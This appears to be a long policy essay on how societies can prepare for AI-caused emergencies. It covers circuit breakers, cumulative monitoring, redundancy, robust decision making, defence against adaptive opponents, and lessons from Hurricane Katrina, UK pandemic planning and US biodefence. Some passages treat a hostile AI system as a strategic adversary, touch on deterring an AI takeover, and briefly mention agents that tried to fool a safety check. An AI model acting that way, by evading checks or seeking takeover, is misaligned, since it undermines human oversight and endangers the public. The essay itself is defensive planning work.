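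Gruetzemacher also argues that systems should disconnect by default if the circuit breaker itself fails. This is sensible for a trading program, which does no harm while it is off. It could be dangerous for an AI system that controls a hospital's oxygen supply, which should default to a simpler backup instead. He generally advises against automating shutdowns of power or other essential infrastructure, because a false alarm would do so much damage. He makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer contain the incident themselves.

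After a halt, engineers have to find out what triggered it. The fix may be simple, such as disabling the channel through which AI agents were coordinating, but Gruetzemacher warns that it may not be. The American stock market could reopen after 15 minutes because traders needed only time, but AI systems that had started a cascade might start it again. His restricted "safe mode" would therefore be useful here too.

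Circuit breakers are much less suitable for gradual losses of control, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", because there is no sudden change to trigger them. He still includes slow capture among the accidental events that he pairs with circuit breakers.

Suppose a circuit breaker stopped companies from delegating more decisions to AI whenever AI's share of decisions rose by more than 7 percentage points in a month. If the share rose by one point a month, the circuit breaker would never take effect, even though the share would rise by 60 points in five years. A fixed limit of 50% would eventually take effect, but there is no reason to think that 50% is dangerous and 49% is safe.

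Even a well-timed halt would achieve little. A stock market still has buyers after a 15-minute pause, but switching off a hospital's AI system will not restore the staff's ability to plan their own shifts if they have not done so without AI for ten years.

### Monitoring for accumulating harm

Monitoring can detect slow changes by adding up small differences over time. The statistician E. S. Page described a way of doing this for factories in 1954. Let *x* be this month's number of errors, and let *k* be a number slightly above the normal monthly average. The running total *S* is then

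*S* (this month) = the larger of 0 and *S* (last month) + *x* − *k*.

Investigators look for a cause when *S* passes a chosen limit. Suppose a benefits office normally makes 10 serious errors a month and has an alarm for any month with more than 20. If the average rises to 13 after the office adopts an AI system, most months will still be well below 20, and the alarm could fail to go off for years. With *k* set at 11.5, the running total would rise by an average of 1.5 a month and reach a limit of 12 after about eight months. The office can detect the increase this way without having expected it or knowing its cause. However, it does need to keep the original average as its standard, because if managers replace the standard with each year's figure, the records will no longer show the increase.

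The office also has to know what to measure. Errors are fairly easy to count, but dependence on AI is harder to measure because everything may seem to be working well. For example, managers could switch an AI system off for a day each year and record how long staff take to do its work. If the time doubles over five years, the organisation is becoming less able to manage without AI, even if no one has been harmed yet.

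In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose that governments make gathering evidence a main aim of AI policy. They expect AI to contribute to problems such as inequality, job losses in particular occupations, and the decline of trust and of the free press, mainly because people and organisations will use it to pursue their own interests. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, relies on news reports. This makes it a poor guide to harm that builds up gradually, because journalists are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a small rise in wrongly refused benefits. They recommend funding research on how people use AI and requiring companies to report harmful events.

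Jackson also suggests encouraging the public to report misbehaving AI, much as the US government encouraged people to report suspicious activity after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He admits that those earlier reports were of limited accuracy and value, but thousands of vague complaints about the same service could still show officials where to look. Companies that share a data centre could also warn one another, since one customer's misbehaving AI system might affect the computing power available to the rest.

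Monitoring by itself does not reduce harm. An organisation should decide in advance what it will do if the figures get worse, such as delaying further automation or retraining staff. Otherwise it may keep debating the cause while its dependence grows.

### Slack and diversity

Slack is spare time or capacity. A factory with two weeks' supply of parts can keep working while a supplier repairs its software, but one with two hours' supply will have to stop. In Perrow's terms, slack loosens the coupling between the factory and its supplier, and it helps regardless of why the supplier failed.

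Diversity means relying on several methods or suppliers that are unlikely to fail together. Wildavsky applied this to energy in his 1979 letter, arguing that a country that used several sources could respond if any one ran short or proved dangerous. Solar power did not depend on central coordination but might be vulnerable to a change in climate, while nuclear power could meet high demand for long periods. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry.

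Using different suppliers can make it less likely that every system fails at once, but it does not necessarily reduce the average amount of harm. Suppose that a region has ten hospitals and that any supplier's AI scheduling system has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year. If all ten hospitals use the same supplier, there is a 5% chance that all of them will be affected. If five use one supplier and five use another, and the suppliers fail independently, the chance of all ten being affected falls to 0.25%, but the chance of at least five being affected rises to nearly 10%. On average, half a hospital a year is affected in both cases. The region benefits from having two suppliers because it can usually send patients from the affected hospitals to the others, if those have spare capacity.

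Using more than one supplier works only if the suppliers are independent. Two scheduling systems with different names may use the same AI model or run in the same data centre, so they could fail on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. The airlines, hospitals and banks affected had little in common except CrowdStrike's software. Jackson cites this as an example of how one company's error can spread through its customers.

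Slack and diversity cost money, because spare parts take up space and a second supplier requires a second contract. In any year without a crisis, managers can save money by cutting both. Jackson adds another problem, which researchers identified after the September 11 attacks. A company may hesitate to pay for protection if it thinks a failure will reach it anyway through a less careful neighbour. If every company reasons like this, none will invest, although all would be better off if they did. Jackson suggests that companies make joint arrangements or that governments take the lead.

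### Recovering and adapting

Recovery depends on having another way to do essential work. Jackson recommends that people keep some money in an account that their AI agents cannot reach, and that infrastructure companies preserve manual controls or older systems. These alternatives may be slower and cost money to maintain. They also require people who know how to use them, so organisations should practise with them regularly.

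Emergencies caused by AI may look familiar but require different repairs. A blackout caused by AI agents would look much like one caused by a storm, but to restore power, engineers would have to find and stop the AI system that was overloading the grid, then correct any false information in the electricity company's records. Local officials might also be unsure what they are allowed to do. Jackson notes that they may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but not to a data centre that seems to be disrupting the local network.

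It is difficult to stop one AI system in a data centre without affecting others. A single building can run systems for many companies, and its operator may be unable to tell which system is causing a problem. Shutting down the whole building to stop a faulty purchasing agent could also cut off a hospital. Jackson recommends building the ability to identify and isolate a single customer's system before anyone needs it.

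Society also has to change in response to what it learns. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from advanced AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. It divides adaptive measures into those that avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or remedy their effects. If criminals can already use AI to imitate anyone's voice, for example, a government could increase the penalties for voice fraud, banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and insurers could compensate the victims. The paper is concerned with systemic effects and loss of control as well as crime.

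They define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which is narrower than the capacity to absorb a shock. A town with a high flood wall can absorb most floods, but it is resilient in their sense only if it can recognise that the floods are changing and build something different. Adapting to AI would require institutions that repeatedly identify new problems, develop responses and put them into practice.

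*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring such capacities in advance. Researchers would first define the outcome they care about, such as resilience to a particular forecast shock, and the resources and abilities likely to affect it, then decide how to measure them. The results could show a government where it is weak, but they depend partly on a forecast, so a country might score well on every shock its officials had imagined and still be unprepared for a different one. Measuring basic functions, such as how long towns could manage without digital payments, would make the score less dependent on predicting the right cause.

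A country can learn from small incidents, since it may have few chances to practise for a large one. Competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data, and AI companies could do the same. Jackson also wants infrastructure operators to be able to work out quickly what happened after an incident, to prevent another and to restore the public's confidence.

### Resilience as policy and as a competitive advantage

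Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience should be the central aim of AI policy. They describe it as action taken before harm occurs that makes people better able to limit it later. It should also make harm less likely after a sudden change, such as the theft of a powerful AI model. They argue for resilience because they see no similar past events and no precise model from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty.

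They group resilience policies into four categories, three of which they consider worthwhile whatever happens with AI:

- protecting institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building general expertise, for example by funding research on risk and employing more technical specialists in government
- developing direct protections, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, and legal protection for whistleblowers

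The fourth category includes making AI models widely available and encouraging competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour these policies but concede that they could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The argument against relying on probabilities is persuasive, but governments still need to set priorities. A government can't afford every policy in the first three categories, and "protecting the free press" doesn't specify how much a finance ministry should spend.

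Jackson gives governments and companies a more self-interested reason to spend on preparation. Drawing on Perrow, he expects a future of "normal AI accidents", in which fast and unpredictable AI agents regularly cause failures in systems that were already complex. These accidents could range from minor errors to losses of billions of dollars, without amounting to a global catastrophe. He describes four possible futures, from one in which the benefits of AI greatly exceed the costs to one in which the reverse is true. A company or country keeps only the benefits that remain after it pays for the accidents, so those that handle accidents well could eventually overtake those that developed advanced AI first.

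He illustrates this with a competitor that adopts advanced AI late but has accident costs 5% lower than the leader's. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of AI to each, *C* the leader's yearly accident costs, and *T* the length of its head start in years. The leader gains *B* − *C* a year and its competitor gains *B* − 0.95*C*. If *B* is larger than *C*, the competitor catches up after using AI for

*T* × (*B* − *C*) ÷ 0.05*C* years.

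Suppose AI's annual benefit, *B*, is $100 billion and the leader has a five-year head start. If accidents cost the leader $90 billion a year, the competitor will catch up in about 11 years. If they cost $20 billion a year, it will need 400 years. Resilience is therefore a powerful advantage only if accidents cancel out most of AI's benefits. Jackson says the incidents so far have been relatively modest, and he agrees that resilience matters more when accidents cost more. His example assumes that costs stay constant and does not subtract what the competitor spent to become more resilient.

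The competitive argument is also limited because a company can profit from AI while other people suffer from its accidents. Greater resilience could make this worse. IRGC (2018), the publisher of a guide to resilience, warns that resilience may not discourage inappropriate risk-taking. If every hospital can manage without its AI supplier for a week, the supplier may feel less pressure to prevent failures. Jackson suggests clearer rules on liability and insurance, which could make suppliers pay for more of the harm they cause.

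Like the "no-regret" options in the Robot Insurgency exercise, most of the measures Jackson recommends work even before anyone has identified the cause of an incident.

### Choosing without a forecast

Planners still have to decide how to divide a budget among these measures. Robust decision making is a method for doing so without agreeing on how likely different futures are. Planners look for a plan that performs acceptably across many possible futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of very long-term policy.

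Suppose an agency could spend its whole budget on circuit breakers, spend it all on manual backups, or split it between the two. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars, for the total cost of each plan in three futures, including the damage the plan fails to prevent.

| Plan | Fast cascade | Slow loss of skills | No serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers only | 4 | 20 | 1 |
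| Manual backups only | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Split budget | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The agency can compare the plans by their regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs. Circuit breakers are the best plan if there is a fast cascade or if nothing serious happens, but in a slow loss of skills they cost $13 billion more than manual backups. Manual backups have their largest regret, $5 billion, in a fast cascade. Splitting the budget is not the best plan in any of these futures, but its regret is at most $2 billion.

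Experts who disagree about probabilities can also use the figures to rule out a plan. If the chance of a slow loss of skills is more than about 15%, splitting the budget has a lower expected cost than circuit breakers alone, whatever the chances of the other two futures. Two experts who put that chance at 20% and 70% can therefore agree to reject relying on circuit breakers alone.

A real analysis would use a computer to test each plan in thousands of futures, each with different assumptions about costs and damage. Analysts would then look for the conditions in which the best plan fails. They might find that splitting the budget works badly if a fast cascade occurs after staff have lost their skills, because the circuit breakers would disconnect AI systems whose work no one could do by hand. The agency could then require a successful manual exercise before it installs each circuit breaker.

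The method can test only the futures that someone has included, which seriously limits its use in preparing for the unforeseen. Lempert and his colleagues therefore favour plans that people can revise as they learn more. The agency could start with a split budget and decide in advance to move money into manual backups if its yearly exercises show that staff are taking longer to do their work without AI.

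## How an adapting opponent changes a plan

A power company that knows how likely each kind of storm is can divide its budget accordingly, because reinforcing some lines doesn't change where storms hit. But an opponent can find out which lines the company reinforced and attack the weak ones, so the choice of target depends on how the company divided its budget.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government had to divide money between counterterrorism and preparing for natural disasters, and economists and risk analysts closely studied how the two threats differ. Their central result is that an opponent, unlike a natural hazard, which strikes by chance, strikes where a weak defence offers it a large gain. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) analyses how to divide a budget in several settings, including one in which the same harm can come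 from an opponent or from chance. His example is public health, since a disease outbreak can be natural or follow a bioterrorist attack. In an earlier working paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), he argued that the Department of Homeland Security did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could misallocate a lot of money as a result.

### An illustration with two sites

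The figures in this example are invented. A planner has 4 units of money to protect a power company's control centre and a payment network. A strike on the undefended control centre would do 100 units of damage, and a strike on the undefended network would do 60. If the planner spends *x* on a site, a strike there does

value ÷ (1 + *x*)

units of damage, so the first unit of money halves the loss and later units achieve less. Only one of the sites will be hit.

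Suppose first that the danger is a hazard with a 10% chance of hitting the control centre and a 90% chance of hitting the network. If the planner spends *x* on the control centre and the rest on the network, the expected loss is

0.1 × 100 ÷ (1 + *x*) + 0.9 × 60 ÷ (5 − *x*).

This is lowest, at 18.4, when the planner spends about 0.8 on the control centre and 3.2 on the network.

An opponent that wanted to do as much damage as possible would attack the control centre, where it could do 55.4 units of damage, rather than the well-defended network, where it could do only 14.3. To limit the damage, the planner should move money to the control centre until an attack on either site would do the same amount. This happens with a split of 2.75 and 1.25, which limits the damage to 26.7 at either site. Moving money in either direction from there would weaken one site, and the opponent would attack that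 one.

| Plan | Control centre | Network | Expected loss to the hazard | Loss to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard plan | 0.8 | 3.2 | 18.4 | 55.4 |
| Opponent plan | 2.75 | 1.25 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Compromise | 1.75 | 2.25 | 20.3 | 36.4 |

If the planner has to choose between the hazard plan and the opponent plan, the opponent plan is better once the chance of facing an opponent exceeds about 22%. The threshold is well below half because using the hazard plan against an opponent adds 28.7 to the expected loss, while using the opponent plan against a hazard adds 8.3.

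Planners can also compromise. When the chance of an opponent is 22%, the compromise in the table has an expected loss of about 23.8, lower than that of either other plan. The opponent plan is the best possible division only when that chance is above about 58%.

These thresholds depend heavily on the example's figures. The hazard usually hits the less valuable site, which makes the two plans very different. If it were equally likely to hit either site, the best plan against it would spend about 2.4 on the control centre and 1.6 on the network, and an opponent could inflict only 29.6.

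*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern in a model with different assumptions. Planners should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when the threat is random, but spread it to protect the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an opponent. Neither rule matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

Another advantage of the opponent plan is that the planner does not need to know what the opponent wants. Whatever its reason for attacking, the opponent can do no more than 26.7 units of damage at either site. A planner who was sure that the opponent wanted only the payment network could put all 4 units there and limit the damage to 12, but if the planner was wrong, an attack on the control centre would do 100 units of damage. This is important for hostile AI because responders are unlikely to know the system's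 motive.

### Displacement

Displacement is the shift of attacks from protected targets to weaker ones. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found evidence of it in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), a statistical study of terrorist incidents. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger defences at US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations elsewhere increased.

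Displacement makes a defence less valuable but not necessarily worthless, because the opponent may have to settle for a less attractive target. In the two-site example, the opponent can do 100 units of damage if the planner spends nothing, and can still do 26.7 units against the best plan.

An opponent can also respond by trying harder at the same target. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, built a model in which the attacker chooses how much effort to make after seeing the defences. In one of their examples, the chance that an attack does damage is

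*a* ÷ 10(*a* + *d* + *c*),

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the security that the site already had. If *c* is 1 and success is worth 500 units of effort to the attacker, its best effort is about 6 against a defender who spends nothing. It rises to 12.5 against a defender who spends 11.5. The chance of damage falls from 8.6% to 5%, but it would have fallen to 3.3% if the attacker had not tried harder. Above 11.5, more spending discourages the attacker, and at 49 it gives up completely.

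Zhuang and Bier conclude that protecting individual sites against attack becomes less worthwhile as the number of sites grows. In one case, a defender with a single site should guard it against terrorism and spend nothing on natural disasters. If the defender gains another site that the attacker wants much more, the defender should guard the new site against terrorism and the original site only against natural disasters. Zhuang and Bier suggest that the Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasised terrorism, and that having many sites to protect favours all-hazards planning, which prepares for effects common to many kinds of emergency.

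Their conclusion does not apply to intelligence or border security, which can protect every site at once. Cutting a hostile AI system off from computing power would similarly help every hospital and power company it might attack. Hardening each organisation separately would be more like guarding individual buildings.

Zhuang and Bier also argue that defenders should generally publicise their defences, because an attacker that can see them may decide not to attack. This resembles Gruetzemacher's argument that visible preparation could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) likewise studies defenders who must commit their resources before an attacker chooses a target. But Zhuang and Bier assume that both sides know how well each defence works. If the defenders have overlooked a weakness, publishing the details of their plan could help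 an attacker find it. Announcing that a power station has a physical shutdown control would be safer than publishing its wiring diagram.

The difference between a hazard and an opponent is less clear in systems made up of people. People may react to a safeguard without trying to defeat it, as China's shareholders did in January 2016.

### The limits of threat scores

The Department of Homeland Security bases its risk methods on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage. An AI agency could easily adopt the same formula for its list of emergencies. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that the formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

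Multiplying the chance of an attack, its chance of success and the damage it would do can rank risks in the wrong order, because the three factors can affect one another. Suppose two networks each have a 10% chance of being attacked this year, and a successful attack on either would do 100 units of damage. An attack on network A always has a 30% chance of success. An attack on network B has a 40% chance of success half the time and no chance the other half, for an average of 20%. Using these averages, an analyst would calculate an expected loss of 3 units for A and 2 for B, and rank A first. But if attackers can tell when B is vulnerable and strike only then, the expected loss at B is 4 units, and B should rank first.

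Publishing the scores can also change the threat. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker that sees the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because those attacks would probably fail. It chooses the third, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen.

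Keeping the scores secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defenders do not know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone initially believes that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can prepare heavily for one attack, which would save 900,000 people from that attack, or lightly for both, which would save 800,000 from either.

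Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it will not, in which case the attacker will try A. Preparing lightly for both would save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for preparing for B alone. A conventional analysis would recommend preparing for B alone because B looks like the attacker's obvious choice. The defenders' original estimates were accurate, but that analysis does not account for what the attacker might learn.

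The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favourable and called threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking down risk. This is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, because officials can use the three headings to organise what they know without multiplying three fixed numbers. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, prefers that a defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible plan and then choose a plan. The two-site example uses this method.

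### When the list is incomplete

The method requires the planner to know which sites could be attacked. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* similarly points out that statistical probability assumes all possible outcomes are known, but terrorists can invent new ones.

Suppose the planner in the two-site example has overlooked a shared software service, where a strike would do 40 units of damage. If a hazard had a 1% chance of hitting it, the oversight would add only 0.4 units to the expected loss. But an opponent that found the service would attack it every time, because it could do more damage there than at either defended site. Spending more on the control centre and the network would not help.

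General preparation would help. The planner could spend 1.5 units on the control centre and 0.5 on the network, which would reduce the possible damage at each to 40. Suppose the remaining 2 units bought backup and recovery capacity that reduced the damage from any strike by 30%. The opponent could then do at most 28 units of damage at any of the three sites. This is slightly worse than the 26.7 the planner expected when the list seemed complete, but much better than 40. But the planner would not know how valuable the missing site was. If it were worth 200, an attack there would still do 140 units of damage.

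An opponent more capable than the planner is likely to find something the planner has overlooked. In the blog posts *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, explained why people can predict the outcome of such a contest without being able to predict the opponent's moves. His example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weaker player can't reliably predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as he does. But the weaker player can predict that Kasparov will win, because he chooses moves that lead to winning positions.

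Random chess moves are unpredictable, but no one would expect them to win. A hazard is unpredictable in the same way, since its effects are not directed at any result. A highly capable opponent is unpredictable because it can find good moves that others have missed. Planners could therefore predict that its attack would cause serious harm without being able to say what form the harm would take, as is also true of many systemic consequences.

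Yudkowsky's argument does not show that a more capable AI system would always win. People are confident in Kasparov because they have seen him beat strong players, and there is no similar record of AI systems fighting governments. Skill also matters less when one side starts with a large disadvantage or has few possible moves. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and a careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses. Physical limits could leave a more capable system with few ways to attack. A capable system can also misjudge its situation, as the agents in the Hugging Face breach did when they tried to fool a check that did not exist.

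Planners who cannot describe an attack in advance can still prepare for its possible results. Aaron Brown, a risk manager, argues in The Business Standard's *How a professional risk manager views threats posed by AI* that disaster has infinitely many paths, most of them impossible to imagine, but relatively few plausible bad outcomes. He recommends "reverse stress tests", in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and ask what they wish others had done earlier to help them survive. For example, hospital managers could imagine a month without computers and decide what supplies and paper records they would need.

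An opponent could also attack the reserves. A hostile system might first try to disable a fuel depot that would keep ten hospitals running after a storm, so planners need to protect the depot or divide the fuel among several depots.

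## How past plans met events they were not written for

Governments have often prepared for one kind of emergency and then faced another. The United States was preparing mainly for terrorism when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In 2020 the United Kingdom had a plan for pandemic influenza but faced a coronavirus. After 2001 the United States built defences against biological attack, which it has mostly used against natural outbreaks. In each case some of the preparation helped and some was useless, so these cases offer evidence of what planners lose when they prepare for the wrong emergency.

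### Terrorism planning and Hurricane Katrina

Long before 2001, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used all-hazards planning, which is built around functions that most emergencies need, such as communications and power, instead of around one cause. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites the response at the Pentagon on September 11, 2001 as an example. Responders there had to manage a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd, and they already had a routine for each.

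In 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department moved most grants for state and local preparedness to an office with a background in law enforcement, because its leaders thought preparing for terrorism had to include preventing it. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected that separating preparation from response would make the response ineffective, according to the House select committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006).

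The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 planning scenarios to work out what police, firefighters and medical crews should be able to do. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear device, nerve gas, plague and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought well-tested responses to them already existed.

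Some local officials complained that the list did not reflect real risks. The department replied that it was using the scenarios to identify the abilities responders would need, not to predict events. It derived 36 "target capabilities" from them, and GAO found that 30 would be useful in any kind of emergency. Five of the other six were for preventing attacks. The count of 30 is generous, since it includes bomb disposal, and it does not measure how much money or practice each capability received.

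The money was much less evenly shared. GAO's figures for the 2005 financial year are:

| Grant programme | Amount ($ million) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security | about 1,100 | Terrorism |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | 885 | Terrorism |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | 400 | Terrorism |
| Assistance to Firefighters | 715 | All hazards |
| Emergency Management Performance | 180 | All hazards |
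| Other | 65 | All hazards |

Terrorism programmes received about 71% of the total. The rules allowed cities to buy equipment for natural disasters if it was also useful in an attack, but local officials often found them stricter in practice. Before Katrina, New Orleans's head of homeland security asked to buy cheap aluminium boats for flood rescues, and the grants office refused. Yet GAO's list of attacks that resemble natural disasters pairs floods with the sabotage of dams and dikes, so the boats could have met the rule. Exercises followed the same priorities. PBS (2006) reported that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed for 2004 were hurricane drills.

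Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed and much of the city flooded. The storm killed 1,326 people and displaced more than 700,000, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006). About 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were temporary. Its national response team once had about 125 people who trained together, but money for the teams ran out after 2002, and by 2005 the teams were little more than lists of names.

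The Inspector General concluded that preparation for terrorism had "overshadowed" preparation for natural hazards. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) made the same criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*, but also blamed the design of the levees and officials at every level of government.

It is harder to show that the focus on terrorism caused the failures. FEMA stopped holding large exercises in 1998, and the Inspector General found no FEMA planning specifically for catastrophic natural disasters before 2001, apart from evacuation plans. Funding for Louisiana under the main all-hazards grant rose from about $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005, so the new terrorism grants did not simply replace older ones. The 15 scenarios can't have had much effect, because the department published the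 first guidance based on them only months before the storm and did not expect to finish implementing it until 2008.

FEMA had rehearsed a disaster very similar to Hurricane Katrina. In July 2004, more than 350 people took part in "Hurricane Pam", a planning exercise in which a Category 3 hurricane flooded New Orleans. Katrina was also a Category 3 storm when it reached Louisiana. But the resulting plan was still a draft when Katrina struck in August 2005, and FEMA's leaders never approved money for a second series of sessions on transport, communications and security. The project cost $1.5 million, less than a tenth of 1% of that year's terrorism grants.

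GAO's *Catastrophic Disasters* (2006) identified weaknesses in evacuation, search and rescue, emergency communications, supplies, shelter, and officials' knowledge of what was happening. Responding to a nuclear or large chemical attack would have required all of these capabilities, so the country was probably also unready for the worst attacks it was planning for. GAO noted that many of the same problems had appeared after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, a decade before FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security, and warned that reorganisation alone would not solve them.

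A capability that is useful in principle can also fail because something it depends on has failed. In the 2004 financial year, grants paid for $925 million of equipment that let different emergency services talk to one another by radio. During Katrina, wind, flooding and power cuts disabled many of the radio networks themselves. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told the House committee that the problem was "basic operability".

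Congress later ordered a stronger system for all kinds of emergencies (Reese and Stienstra, 2021, *National Preparedness*). For its 2019 national assessment, FEMA started with 59 threats and hazards and chose nine scenarios, some natural and some human-caused (FEMA, 2020).

### Influenza planning and COVID-19

The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that the health department had spent £560 million on two influenza drugs by 2013. In October 2016 the government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic with more than 900 participants.

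The strategy stated that officials could adapt it to another disease, such as SARS, a coronavirus disease that had spread to several countries in 2003. But it also assumed that no one could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and that trying would waste resources. This was reasonable for influenza, because people who catch it often infect others within two or three days, so contact tracing is usually too slow to stop it. The strategy therefore concentrated on treating patients and managing large numbers of deaths until a vaccine was ready.

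Other diseases appeared separately in the government's list of national risks. The 2017 edition estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, while an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. Planners had thus not considered a disease other than influenza that spread widely, as COVID-19 did.

The retired judge Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, criticised this approach in her *Module 1 Report* (2024). She concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, with an outdated strategy that was hard to adapt. She considered it understandable to prioritise influenza, but not to plan for it so exclusively. According to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the inquiry also found that better preparation might have reduced the deaths and economic damage.

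Some of the influenza preparation was still useful. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic and used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Hospitals also received masks and gloves from the influenza stockpile. But the stockpile contained no gowns, although scientific advisers had recommended buying them in 2019, and the influenza drugs did not work against a coronavirus.

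The most serious gap was in testing and contact tracing. COVID-19 generally takes longer than influenza to pass from one person to the next, which makes tracing more likely to work. South Korea expanded its testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and used both heavily in 2020. The UK had too little capacity and stopped tracing most contacts outside hospitals and similar settings on March 12. British officials had held a smaller exercise on MERS in February 2016, and participants had asked for a study of South Korea's outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The knowledge the UK needed was available, but its main plan did not include it.

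Planning for the wrong disease was only part of the UK's difficulty. Cygnus had shown that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic either, and officials had not finished correcting the problems it found when COVID-19 arrived. They had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a withdrawal agreement. As with Katrina, the plan was both narrow and incomplete, and an inquiry can't easily separate the effects of these two faults.

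The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent body responsible for preparedness. It also recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case for each risk.

### Biodefence and natural outbreaks

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

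Companies had little reason to develop drugs for attacks that might never happen, so the government offered to buy the drugs. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for this. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take promising drugs and vaccines through the expensive later stages of development. The Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medical supplies created in 1999, acquired antibiotics, anthrax vaccine and enough smallpox vaccine for every American.

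The stockpile was least useful when a natural outbreak required large amounts of ordinary equipment. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it sent tens of millions of masks to the states, but the government did not replace most of them. In early 2020, health officials estimated that the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion high-grade masks that the country might need in a severe pandemic. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade.

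The managers had a sensible reason for these priorities. Hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers, but no one could buy anthrax vaccine in an emergency unless the government had ordered it beforehand. Their reasoning failed because every country wanted masks at the same time.

BARDA was more helpful because it could buy things no one had thought of in 2006. When COVID-19 appeared, BARDA already had specialist staff and the legal power to sign large contracts quickly. It supported vaccines including Moderna's, which regulators authorised in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Pentagon's research agency had helped Moderna earlier, offering it up to $25 million in 2013 to develop its method against both natural diseases and biological weapons. But Congress also spent tens of billions of dollars after the pandemic began,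 so biodefence deserves only part of the credit.

Manufacturing had a worse record. In 2012 the government chose Emergent BioSolutions, which supplied its anthrax vaccine, to run one of three centres that would make vaccines in an emergency. No one had shown that the company's Baltimore factory could make vaccines on the scale an emergency would require. In 2021 workers there contaminated millions of doses of the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. A congressional investigation found that quality problems at the factory had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

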